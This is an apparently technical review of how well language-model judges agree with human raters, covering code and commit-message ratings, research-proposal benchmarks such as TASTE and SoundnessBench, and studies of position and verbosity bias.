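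On half of the commit messages, people's ratings of how well the message explained the reason for the change differed by at least two points. GPT-4 agreed with the pooled label on these messages at an alpha of 0.63, while the raters agreed with one another at only 0.40. The fairer comparison is with a held-out person, who reached 0.57, and GPT-4's lead over that person was not statistically significant.

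A second problem is that selecting items because people disagreed about them can lower the human baseline so much that even an ordinary rater appears better than human. On code summaries that received three different ratings for content, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out human baseline by 0.43. The researchers then put a person in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. That person led the human baseline by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo, on the same terms, led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

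The researchers also tested three newer judges. The table shows their agreement with the pooled label over all items, alongside that of the best judge from each original study: GPT-4-turbo for code summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

| Quality judged | Held-out person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
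| Summary content, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Summary conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Summary conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Summary fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Summary fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit message, what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message, why it changed | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
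| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

None of the newer judges beats the original judge on more than four of the nine rows, and none matches the held-out person on any. All three are better than GPT-4 at judging whether a commit message describes the change, but worse at judging whether it explains the reason for it.

The newer judges compare less well with human raters on the items where those raters agree most. When all three raters gave a code summary the same mark for content, the newer judges' agreement with that mark was only 0.52 to 0.68. On the contested explanations in commit messages, their agreement was 0.50 to 0.56, above the 0.40 between raters but below the held-out person's 0.57.

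The comparison slightly favors the older judges, though. The original studies picked their best judge, and in one case its prompting method, using the same human ratings. The newer judges then used those prompts unchanged. They might do better with prompts written for them, so the results don't show that judging ability has stalled.

### Judges that agree with one another

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three language-model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated how comprehensively the analyses covered each step of the Court's legal test. The students' ratings covered 22 cases.

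The judges agreed with one another more than the students did (an alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but each judge's correlation with the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share a pattern of their own and can't replace human evaluation.

The alpha of 0.09 makes the students look more divided than they were. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all the ratings were high, so alpha discounts most of that agreement as chance. The narrow range also makes the students' average a poor target for judges to match. Using 0.09 as R₁, the highest correlation a judge could be expected to reach with the average of three students is about 0.48, and one student would correlate with the average of the other two at about 0.12. Compared with those figures, GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is respectable, and even the lowest-scoring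 judge does slightly better than a student would.

This calculation is rough, because alpha also penalises differences in strictness and the sample is small. Still, the low correlations are only weak evidence that the judges misread the legal reasoning, and the judges' agreement with one another is only weak evidence that they read it correctly, since different models can make the same errors. The judges also barely agreed on conciseness, where their alpha was 0.08. But both groups ranked the three prompts used with GPT-5.4 in the same order, so either group's scores would have led to the same choice of prompt.

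### What a judge better than its raters would look like

If raters make independent mistakes, a better judge should agree with each rater more than the raters agree with one another, and its correlation with their average should approach the maximum their mistakes allow. For example, when two raters correlate at 0.5, a perfect judge would correlate with each of them at √0.5, or about 0.71.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) provides a mild example of this. Four people and a judge rated 168 images. The judge's correlation with the average of the four people was 0.698, while each person's correlation with the average of the other three was between 0.587 and 0.657. The judge was compared with an average of four people instead of three, but by the formula that raises the correlation by only about 0.02. The judge may have been slightly more consistent than a person, although it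 could also have shared the panel's biases.

If raters share a mistake, a judge that avoids it may score no better than one that makes errors of its own. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a disagreement may mean that the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or the text supports both readings.

Where correctness labels exist, they can settle disagreements between judges and human raters. Elsewhere, researchers can ask people to review the disagreements. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) did this with SummEval in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* A summary was labelled faithful to its article only if all three experts had given it full marks for consistency. They reviewed 100 summaries on which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the label did not all agree.

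In 34 cases, both models reported unsupported content in a summary that all three experts had passed, and the reviewers agreed with the models every time. In another 29, both models found nothing wrong with a summary that at least one expert had marked down, and the reviewers agreed with the models in 21. The experts' consistency ratings were the most reliable in SummEval, with an estimated ceiling of 0.98, so high reliability evidently doesn't rule out shared oversights. The two reviewers had also written the study, and they saw the models' explanations, which may have swayed them.

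Blinded review provides stronger evidence. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used it to check labels disputed by GPT-6 or by JEV, a much cheaper judge that returns verdicts without written reasoning. The reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 disputed JudgeBench items and with JEV on one.

Reviewing only the disagreements misses mistakes that the judge and the raters share. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 31 apparent errors by GPT-4o and found that the annotators had been wrong in 13, but it did not check the items on which GPT-4o and the annotators agreed. A fuller test would include a random sample of those items and hide from the reviewers which verdicts came from a model.

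## Judging research ideas

Research proposals are hard to judge because there are no experimental results yet to check a judgment against, and experienced researchers often disagree about which of two proposals is better. Newer judges are much better at problems with checkable answers, but the evidence is mixed on whether they also judge research ideas better. On one benchmark, most leading models do no better than chance. In two other studies, a strong model agrees with experts at least as well as the experts agree with one another.

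### How TASTE collects its labels

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. AI safety research looks for ways to understand and prevent harm from AI systems. Much of it concerns systems that don't exist yet, which makes its value hard to check.

The process started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for a four-month fellowship. For each one, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted it, such as what research would help when defences that score well on benchmarks fail against new attacks. Opus 4.6 then drafted 80 proposals per question. Several rounds of selection, with Opus 4.6 as the grader and some human review, reduced these to 135 proposals on 45 questions.

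Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals, four to each question. Each first worked alone, marking every proposal from 1 to 5 and rating their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their marks. The time allotted averaged about six minutes of solo work and four minutes of discussion per proposal.

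The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals on the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

| Preferences included | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
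| Strong confidence, after discussion, marks at least 2 apart | 83% | 19 |

Discussion brought researchers into closer agreement with the other pair only when they came out of it strongly confident. The last two rows are based on few comparisons. In 17% of cases, the researchers disagreed because one had misread the proposal, a mistake that talking could fix. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty.

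The benchmark keeps a pair of proposals if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals may answer different questions. Baig and colleagues also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement by drawing one score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair and comparing the two. These comparisons matched the labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

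### Most models are near chance

Nineteen models released between October 2025 and August 2026 scored between 41% and 60%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general benchmarks for AI agents and Opus 5 is newer than Fable 5.

With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and probably by more, because the same proposals appear in more than one pair. So even a score of 60% is weak evidence of skill. If 19 models each guessed independently, at least one would reach 60% about 40% of the time.

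Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning is better evidence that it wasn't just lucky. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved with effort in both formats. However, both tests use the same 92 pairs, so chance could have affected both results in the same way.

The prompt matters as much as the choice of model. Fable 5 scored 46% without the rubric the researchers had used and 60% with it. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences to the rubric raised the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they inferred crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

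The models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although the rubric told researchers not to, and this could explain a score below 50%. They based 42% of their explanations on the question when both proposals answered the same one, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different ones. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

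A judge that had no view on the proposals would score about 50%, so a score well below that would mean it had consistent preferences that differed from the researchers'. Some evidence suggests that models share such preferences. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), models chose among possible next steps for a research project, and some of the choices that differed from the human authors' were shared across models. In *TIGER* (2026), three models rated 2,000 research ideas, and their rankings of the ideas for each request correlated at 0.51 to 0.62.

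### Studies that favour strong judges

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InsightPro*, built a database that condenses 256,227 AI papers into short findings and open problems, which AI agents can consult when they look for research ideas. They used model judges to compare the resulting ideas with those of other idea-generating systems, across 38 research areas and five generator models, and measured how closely the judges matched experts. The correlation with experts was 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.57 between experts, so the stronger judge matched the experts about as closely as they matched one another. The two judges come from different companies and differ in more than size, so the gain can't be attributed to any single difference between them.

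In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) looked for ideas that make sense but that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring building blocks, and their method picked promising sets of three. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also picked sets from the same list, and others were drawn at random. Opus 4.7 then wrote up every set using the same prompt. A language-model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 58% of the time.

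That is close to the best possible result. Suppose that for every pair of ideas, 70% of experts prefer the same one. Two random experts then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and even a judge that always sides with the majority matches a random expert only 70% of the time. If the split varies from pair to pair but overall agreement stays at 58%, the limit is lower. By the same reasoning, no judge could have scored much above 62% on TASTE's unfiltered labels, where researchers agreed 53% of the time.

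The largest of these studies, *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to judges. In it, 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 blind comparisons of ideas from 14 models and five agent designs. The best of 14 language-model judges reached 72.56% "soft accuracy" on overall quality, and most stayed below 70%. They struggled most clearly with feasibility, which suggests that they fail to spot ideas that sound plausible but wouldn't work. Chen and colleagues conclude that judges can't yet reliably reproduce expert preferences.

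The experts agreed with one another on only 56.8% of these comparisons, but this figure can't be measured against the best judge's much higher soft accuracy. The experts could also call a tie or reject both ideas, and their agreement figure must count more than two outcomes, while soft accuracy presumably gives partial credit for ties. With only two possible verdicts, 56.8% agreement would give a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.14 at most, and the experts' alpha was 0.61.

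### Why the results differ

TASTE filters out pairs on which researchers were unsure or saw little difference. This should raise the score a good judge could reach, so it can't explain the low scores. The experts in Artiles and colleagues' study agreed with one another much less than TASTE's did, yet the judge in that study did better.

Sample size explains part of the gap, since Fable 5's 60% on TASTE is statistically compatible with 68%. The scores of about 18 other models, which are near 50%, are harder to attribute to noise. But all the models were tested on the same 92 labels, most of which depend on one researcher's marks, so if those labels are unusual, they could lower every model's score.

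A more likely explanation is that TASTE's proposals are unusually similar in quality. One system wrote all of them in one format, and Opus 4.6 had already graded and discarded most of its drafts. Flaws that a language model could easily spot were therefore mostly gone before the researchers saw the proposals, and the remaining differences were ones that a model had missed or given little weight. This puts language-model judges at a disadvantage. JudgeBench put GPT-4o at a similar disadvantage by using questions that were hard for it.

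The ideas in *Ideation Arena* came from systems that differed widely in quality. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 1,099.5 alone and 1,276.5 inside an agent called AI-Researcher. On the usual chess-style scale, that gap means experts would prefer the agent's idea about 73% of the time. A judge could do well there just by recognising the better system's work. Writing style can't be the whole explanation, though, because one model wrote up all of Artiles and colleagues' ideas.

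*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) provides a way to test some of these explanations. Ho and colleagues extracted 1,099 proposals from papers by many human authors, all submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and removed the results. Each judge decided whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The labels come from the conference reviewers' scores for soundness. Ho and colleagues kept only papers on which reviewers broadly agreed, and left out those with middling scores.

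Judges still did poorly, approving 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones across 12 models. The reviewers had seen the finished papers, so the labels could reflect results the judges hadn't seen. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers label 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers labeled unsound.

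A judge may approve most proposals because it is lenient or because it cannot tell good proposals from bad. Averaging the share of unsound proposals it rejects with the share of sound ones it approves helps separate these causes, since a judge that guesses or gives every proposal the same verdict scores 50%. The table shows this average for five of the judges, under the standard prompt and under a strict one with instructions to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong.

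| Judge | Unsound rejected | Sound approved | Average | Average, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.5% | 98.9% | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.8% | 98.4% | 56% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 96.1% | 61% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 63% | 69% |

Under the standard prompt, the newer OpenAI and Google models are better at telling the two groups apart. That advantage disappears under the strict prompt, because GPT-5.4 rejects every proposal and the two Gemini models perform about equally well. Opus 4.6 improves under the strict prompt, which suggests that much of its problem was being too lenient. This leniency wouldn't hurt Opus 4.6 on TASTE, where judging is pairwise and needs no threshold for approval.

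Model size helps much less. In the Qwen3.5 family, going from 2 billion to 35 billion parameters raised the share of sound proposals that the model approved from 71.8% to 92.8%, but lowered the share of unsound ones that it rejected from 31.0% to 19.2%. The average of the two rates rose only from 51% to 56%.

Another experiment supports the idea that the size of the differences matters. Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments plainly didn't fit the hypothesis, and GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model can evidently reject badly broken plans, though it approves about a third of the plans that reviewers found unsound for subtler reasons. If TASTE's selection process removed the badly broken proposals, scores near chance are less surprising.

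On TASTE, the researchers spent about ten minutes on a proposal, and the models wrote at most a few thousand tokens from the text they were given. More time might help both, as it seems to have helped Fable 5. Access to the literature may matter less, since ignorance of earlier work caused only 9% of the researchers' disagreements. On SoundnessBench, an evaluator that searches the literature still approved 65.7% of unsound proposals at its strictest setting. Its average was 54%, so search didn't make up for weak judgement, at least in that system.

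### When experiments settle the question

Low agreement with researchers could also mean that the researchers are wrong. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores the results of experiments instead of relying on human preferences. A model receives one of eight machine-learning problems and decides which experiments to run. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and reports the results, so the model's own programming skill has little effect on the comparison. The model then plans another experiment, and this repeats until it has used 40 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip or five days have passed.

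Twenty-four human experts attempted the same problems under the same limits, with at least two experts per problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much computing time each side needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. These models' final scores have improved more slowly, doubling relative to the expert's about every 14.6 months.

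These results rule out the broad claim that language models lack research judgement. They are weaker evidence about how well models judge proposals in advance. In TasteVal, the model doesn't have to choose the problem, and it gets quick feedback, so it can learn from a poor first experiment and change course. A judge on TASTE has to compare two untested plans without such feedback.

Choosing a problem may also be a different skill from designing experiments. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design studies better than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared models' proposals with later papers and found nearly the reverse, with models closer to researchers in choice of direction than in concrete approach. Both studies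 had models generate ideas instead of judging them, but TASTE's overall marks combine problem choice and study design, so a judge could go wrong on either.

Finding out whether the judges or the researchers are right about TASTE's proposals would require carrying out both projects in a sample of the pairs on which they disagree. Artiles and colleagues tried a partial version of this test by running ideas through an automated research pipeline and having the resulting reports rated blind. In safety research, though, even a finished project may not settle the dispute if its value depends on how future AI systems behave.

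## Position bias and verbosity bias

Some of a judge's errors come from features of an answer unrelated to its quality. Position bias leads a judge to favour an answer because of where it appears, and verbosity bias leads it to favour a longer answer that is no better. Judges that solve hard problems well tend to change their verdicts less when two answers swap places. But a newer model isn't always less biased than its predecessor, and there is no clear sign that verbosity bias shrinks as judges get stronger.

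### Two measures of position bias

To test for position bias, researchers show a judge the same two answers twice, swapping their order. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. Another measure is the distance between one half and the share of all verdicts that favor the answer shown first. Norman and colleagues report both measures and call the second "position bias".

Suppose two judges each compare ten pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 20 verdicts per judge, and neither ever calls a tie.

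| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins in both orders | 6 pairs | 6 pairs |
| Answer shown first wins both times | 4 pairs | 2 pairs |
| Answer shown second wins both times | 0 pairs | 2 pairs |
| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Verdicts for the answer shown first | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Distance from one half | 0.20 | 0 |

Each judge flips on four pairs. All of X's flips favour the answer shown first, while Y's flips cancel out. Y therefore has a bias score of 0, although order decides four of its ten comparisons. Without ties, the score cannot exceed half the flip rate.

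A low bias score may be enough for a benchmark that randomises answer order and reports only averages, but it isn't when individual verdicts matter, because Y's verdict on those four pairs depends on which answer came first.

### Early findings

In 2023, the order of two answers could decide which one a language-model judge preferred. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, with ChatGPT on 80 questions, using ChatGPT and GPT-4 as judges. The prompt instructed both judges not to let the order affect them. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 instead favored the first answer, and Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second.

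GPT-4 was the steadier judge, changing its verdict when the answers were swapped in 46.3% of cases, against 82.5% for ChatGPT. When Vicuna's answers were compared with those of the weaker Alpaca-13B, the rates dropped to 5.0% for GPT-4 and 52.5% for ChatGPT. Position evidently mattered most when the answers were close in quality. Zheng and colleagues found that Vicuna itself was a much worse judge, giving consistent verdicts only 11% to 16% of the time, partly because it often ignored the required format.

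*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 judges on more than 150,000 comparisons. It also repeated some prompts with the answers in the same order, to check that the verdicts that flipped when the order was swapped weren't just random variation. The quality gap between answers strongly affected consistency, while their length had very little effect. The same judge could favour the first answer on one task and the second on another.

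The AlpacaEval benchmark uses a judge to compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model, and developers could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. It then estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. The correction adjusts the win rate but doesn't change the judge, so individual verdicts are as biased as before.

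### The 2026 audit

Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench for all 21 of their judges, and flip rates on MT-Bench and JudgeBench for 17 of them. The table shows 14 judges.

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.053 | 0.078 | 0.181 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.127 | 0.380 |
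| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.137 | 0.196 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.074 | 0.146 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 0.041 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.253 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 |

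Several strong judges have almost no position bias, and the small Qwen 3 8B has the most. Across all 21 judges, the rank correlation between position bias and kappa on JudgeBench is about −0.6, so better problem-solvers tend to be less biased.

Newer flagship models, however, don't have lower scores. The increase from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 is small enough to be chance, but the increase to GPT-5.4 isn't. Scores also rose from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro and, slightly, from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, the score fell from 0.047 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.013 for GPT-5.4-mini, although their flip rates on MT-Bench are similar. Like Judge Y's flips, GPT-5.4-mini's mostly cancel out.

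The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, two models of the same generation, is larger than any of these changes. Size may not be the only cause, since Pro could use up to 128 tokens for reasoning and Flash could use none. GPT-5.4 also ran without its built-in reasoning.

Without ties, the stated formula cannot give a judge a bias score above half its flip rate, yet nine of the 17 judges have one. Qwen 3 8B's score exceeds its whole flip rate. Either ties affect the scores or the scale is doubled. If ties count as verdicts against the first answer, a judge can get a higher score just by calling more ties. Small differences in score between judges therefore deserve little weight.

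### Harder questions

The average flip rate rises from 0.099 on MT-Bench to 0.173 on JudgeBench, but the change differs widely between judges. The rate triples for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, and falls for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 flips more often than GPT-4.1 on MT-Bench but much less often on JudgeBench.

On JudgeBench, the rank correlation between a judge's kappa and its flip rate is −0.89. Part of this correlation is automatic, because only one answer in each pair is right, so a judge that flips between them must be wrong once. But a judge that can solve the problem would also plausibly pick the right answer in either position. In many MT-Bench comparisons, neither answer is clearly better, so the ability to solve problems protects a judge less from position bias.

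### Repeatable verdicts can still be biased

Norman and colleagues also ran each comparison several times to see whether judges repeated their verdicts. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came next with 0.988. These two judges also had the most position bias.

A judge that always picked the answer shown first would give the same verdict every time it saw the answers in the same order. Testing whether its verdict depends on position therefore requires swapping the answers, since repeating the comparison in the same order only tests whether the judge is stable.

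MiniMax M2.7 flips about as often as Qwen, but its position bias is only 0.020 and its reliability, 0.888, is the lowest of the 17 judges. A single MiniMax run matches its own majority verdict 94.3% of the time. If its deviations are independent, two runs would disagree on roughly 11% of comparisons even without a swap, so randomness could account for more than half of its 18% flip rate. Two Qwen runs would disagree on only about 1% without a swap, so nearly all of Qwen's flips come from the swap.

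### Close comparisons and the layout of the prompt

MT-Bench overstates how consistent judges are on close comparisons. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested smaller and larger judges from three model families on 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand, and on 200 student essays with human marks. On the school texts, Gemma 3 12B gave the same verdict whichever text came first for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ranking, but for only 57% of the closest pairs.

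In the Gemma family, the 4-billion-parameter model was consistent on only 22% of all the school-text pairs, compared with 76% for the 12-billion-parameter model. Consistency improved much less with size in the other families, and on the essays GPT-5.4-mini was less consistent than the smaller GPT-5.4-nano (73% versus 79%).

GPT-5.4-mini's results are another reason to report flip rate and bias score together. On the school texts, mini flipped on 20% of pairs and nano on 22%, but 97% of mini's flips favoured the text shown first, compared with 61% of nano's. Mini's bias score was therefore about 0.09 and nano's about 0.02. On the essays, 97% of mini's flips favoured the text shown second.

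Brocai and Becker argue that such flips often do little harm, because they are concentrated in pairs that barely affect a ranking. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of pairs, yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' at 0.676. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on 78% and reached 0.691. This works only if the judge is given each pair in both orders, so that its flips count as ties. Consistency on the pairs furthest apart predicted ranking accuracy much better than overall consistency did. But close pairs will matter more when researchers compare leading models of similar quality.

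Position bias also depends on the layout of the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles, all cut to a similar length. With the article placed before the summaries, DeepSeek V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. With the article placed after them, it picked whichever came second on 26% of pairs and whichever came first on 7%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

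Flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%. GPT-oss 120B, which reasoned before answering, was the steadiest judge. GPT-5-mini, set to minimal reasoning, was no steadier than the older GPT-4o-mini. It flipped on 27% of pairs with the article first and 49% with the article last, compared with 28% and 46% for GPT-4o-mini.

A judge with little bias on MT-Bench can have a great deal on another task. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini have similar bias scores in Norman and colleagues' audit (0.041 and 0.047), but on news summaries *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 908 order-dependent results for Haiku and 329 for GPT-4o-mini. Haiku chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of its 908 cases, and whichever came first both times in one. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertisements, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average when the answers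 were swapped.

### Is verbosity bias disappearing?

Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias as the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. They suggest that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two model generations, but caution against applying the result to other tasks or rubrics.

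These correlations show no trend with judge strength. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, two of the weakest judges on JudgeBench, both have a correlation of 0.0011, while Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 0.0032. The evidence that the effect has declined comes from comparing these correlations with 2023 studies that measured it differently.

The correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, even a judge that ignored length would typically show a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, by chance. It is unlikely that the correlations for all 21 judges would fall below 0.011, and most below 0.005, unless something in the calculation reduced them.

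Zarei and colleagues used almost the same measure on summaries of uncontrolled length and found a correlation of about 0.25. Their judges included GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss 120B, which scored only 0.010 and 0.002 in the audit. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which the judge picked a winner, and winners were on average 13 or 14 words longer than losers. But a longer summary may include more of the important facts, so this preference isn't necessarily bias.

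Soumik (2026) tried to separate length from quality in *Judging the Judges*, which is not the similarly titled paper by Shi and colleagues. Each of the 50 test pairs contained a short answer and a version that Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie, so the bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The tests ran between April and June 2025.

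| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Same, with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

Norman and colleagues' audit includes all five judges, and none has a correlation above 0.004. The difference in design helps explain the contrast with Soumik's results. MT-Bench's answers vary in quality as well as length, and a large quality gap can hide a preference for length. Soumik's pairs differ in little besides length, so even a mild preference can decide the verdict. Soumik's scores therefore measure how judges behave when quality is nearly equal, and overstate how often length would change a typical verdict.

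Soumik's test used 50 pairs, which leaves each score uncertain by up to about 0.28 either way, so Claude's apparent preference for brevity could be chance. In 16 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so the longer answer wasn't the padded one. No people rated the pairs, and some readers might reasonably prefer the extra explanation.

In a separate test, the judges compared 25 pairs, each containing a full answer and a version cut to about 40% of that length. They picked the full answer 88% to 100% of the time. This suggests that even Claude and GPT-4o, which had shown no preference for padding, can tell when a longer answer is more complete.

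Capability doesn't explain the pattern in the padding test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the cheaper Flash, although the difference is within the margin of error, and the two judges without a clear preference for length came from different companies. A weaker result from 2023 suggests that capability does matter. Zheng and colleagues padded answers by repeating items in a list, and GPT-4 resisted this better than the other judges. The results may differ because recognising plain repetition is easier than deciding whether an elaboration is useful.

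Formatting had a larger effect than length for most of Soumik's judges. When comparing plain prose with the same content in headings, bullet points and bold text, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.68 to +0.76 in favour of the formatted version. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five judges, scored only +0.10. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while the other four judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

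### Swapping the order

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, this raised agreement with people for all five of Soumik's judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. Only the largest gain, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was statistically significant. People had called 24% of these comparisons ties, so some of the gain may come from the extra ties the rule creates.

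The same rule lowered accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
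| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

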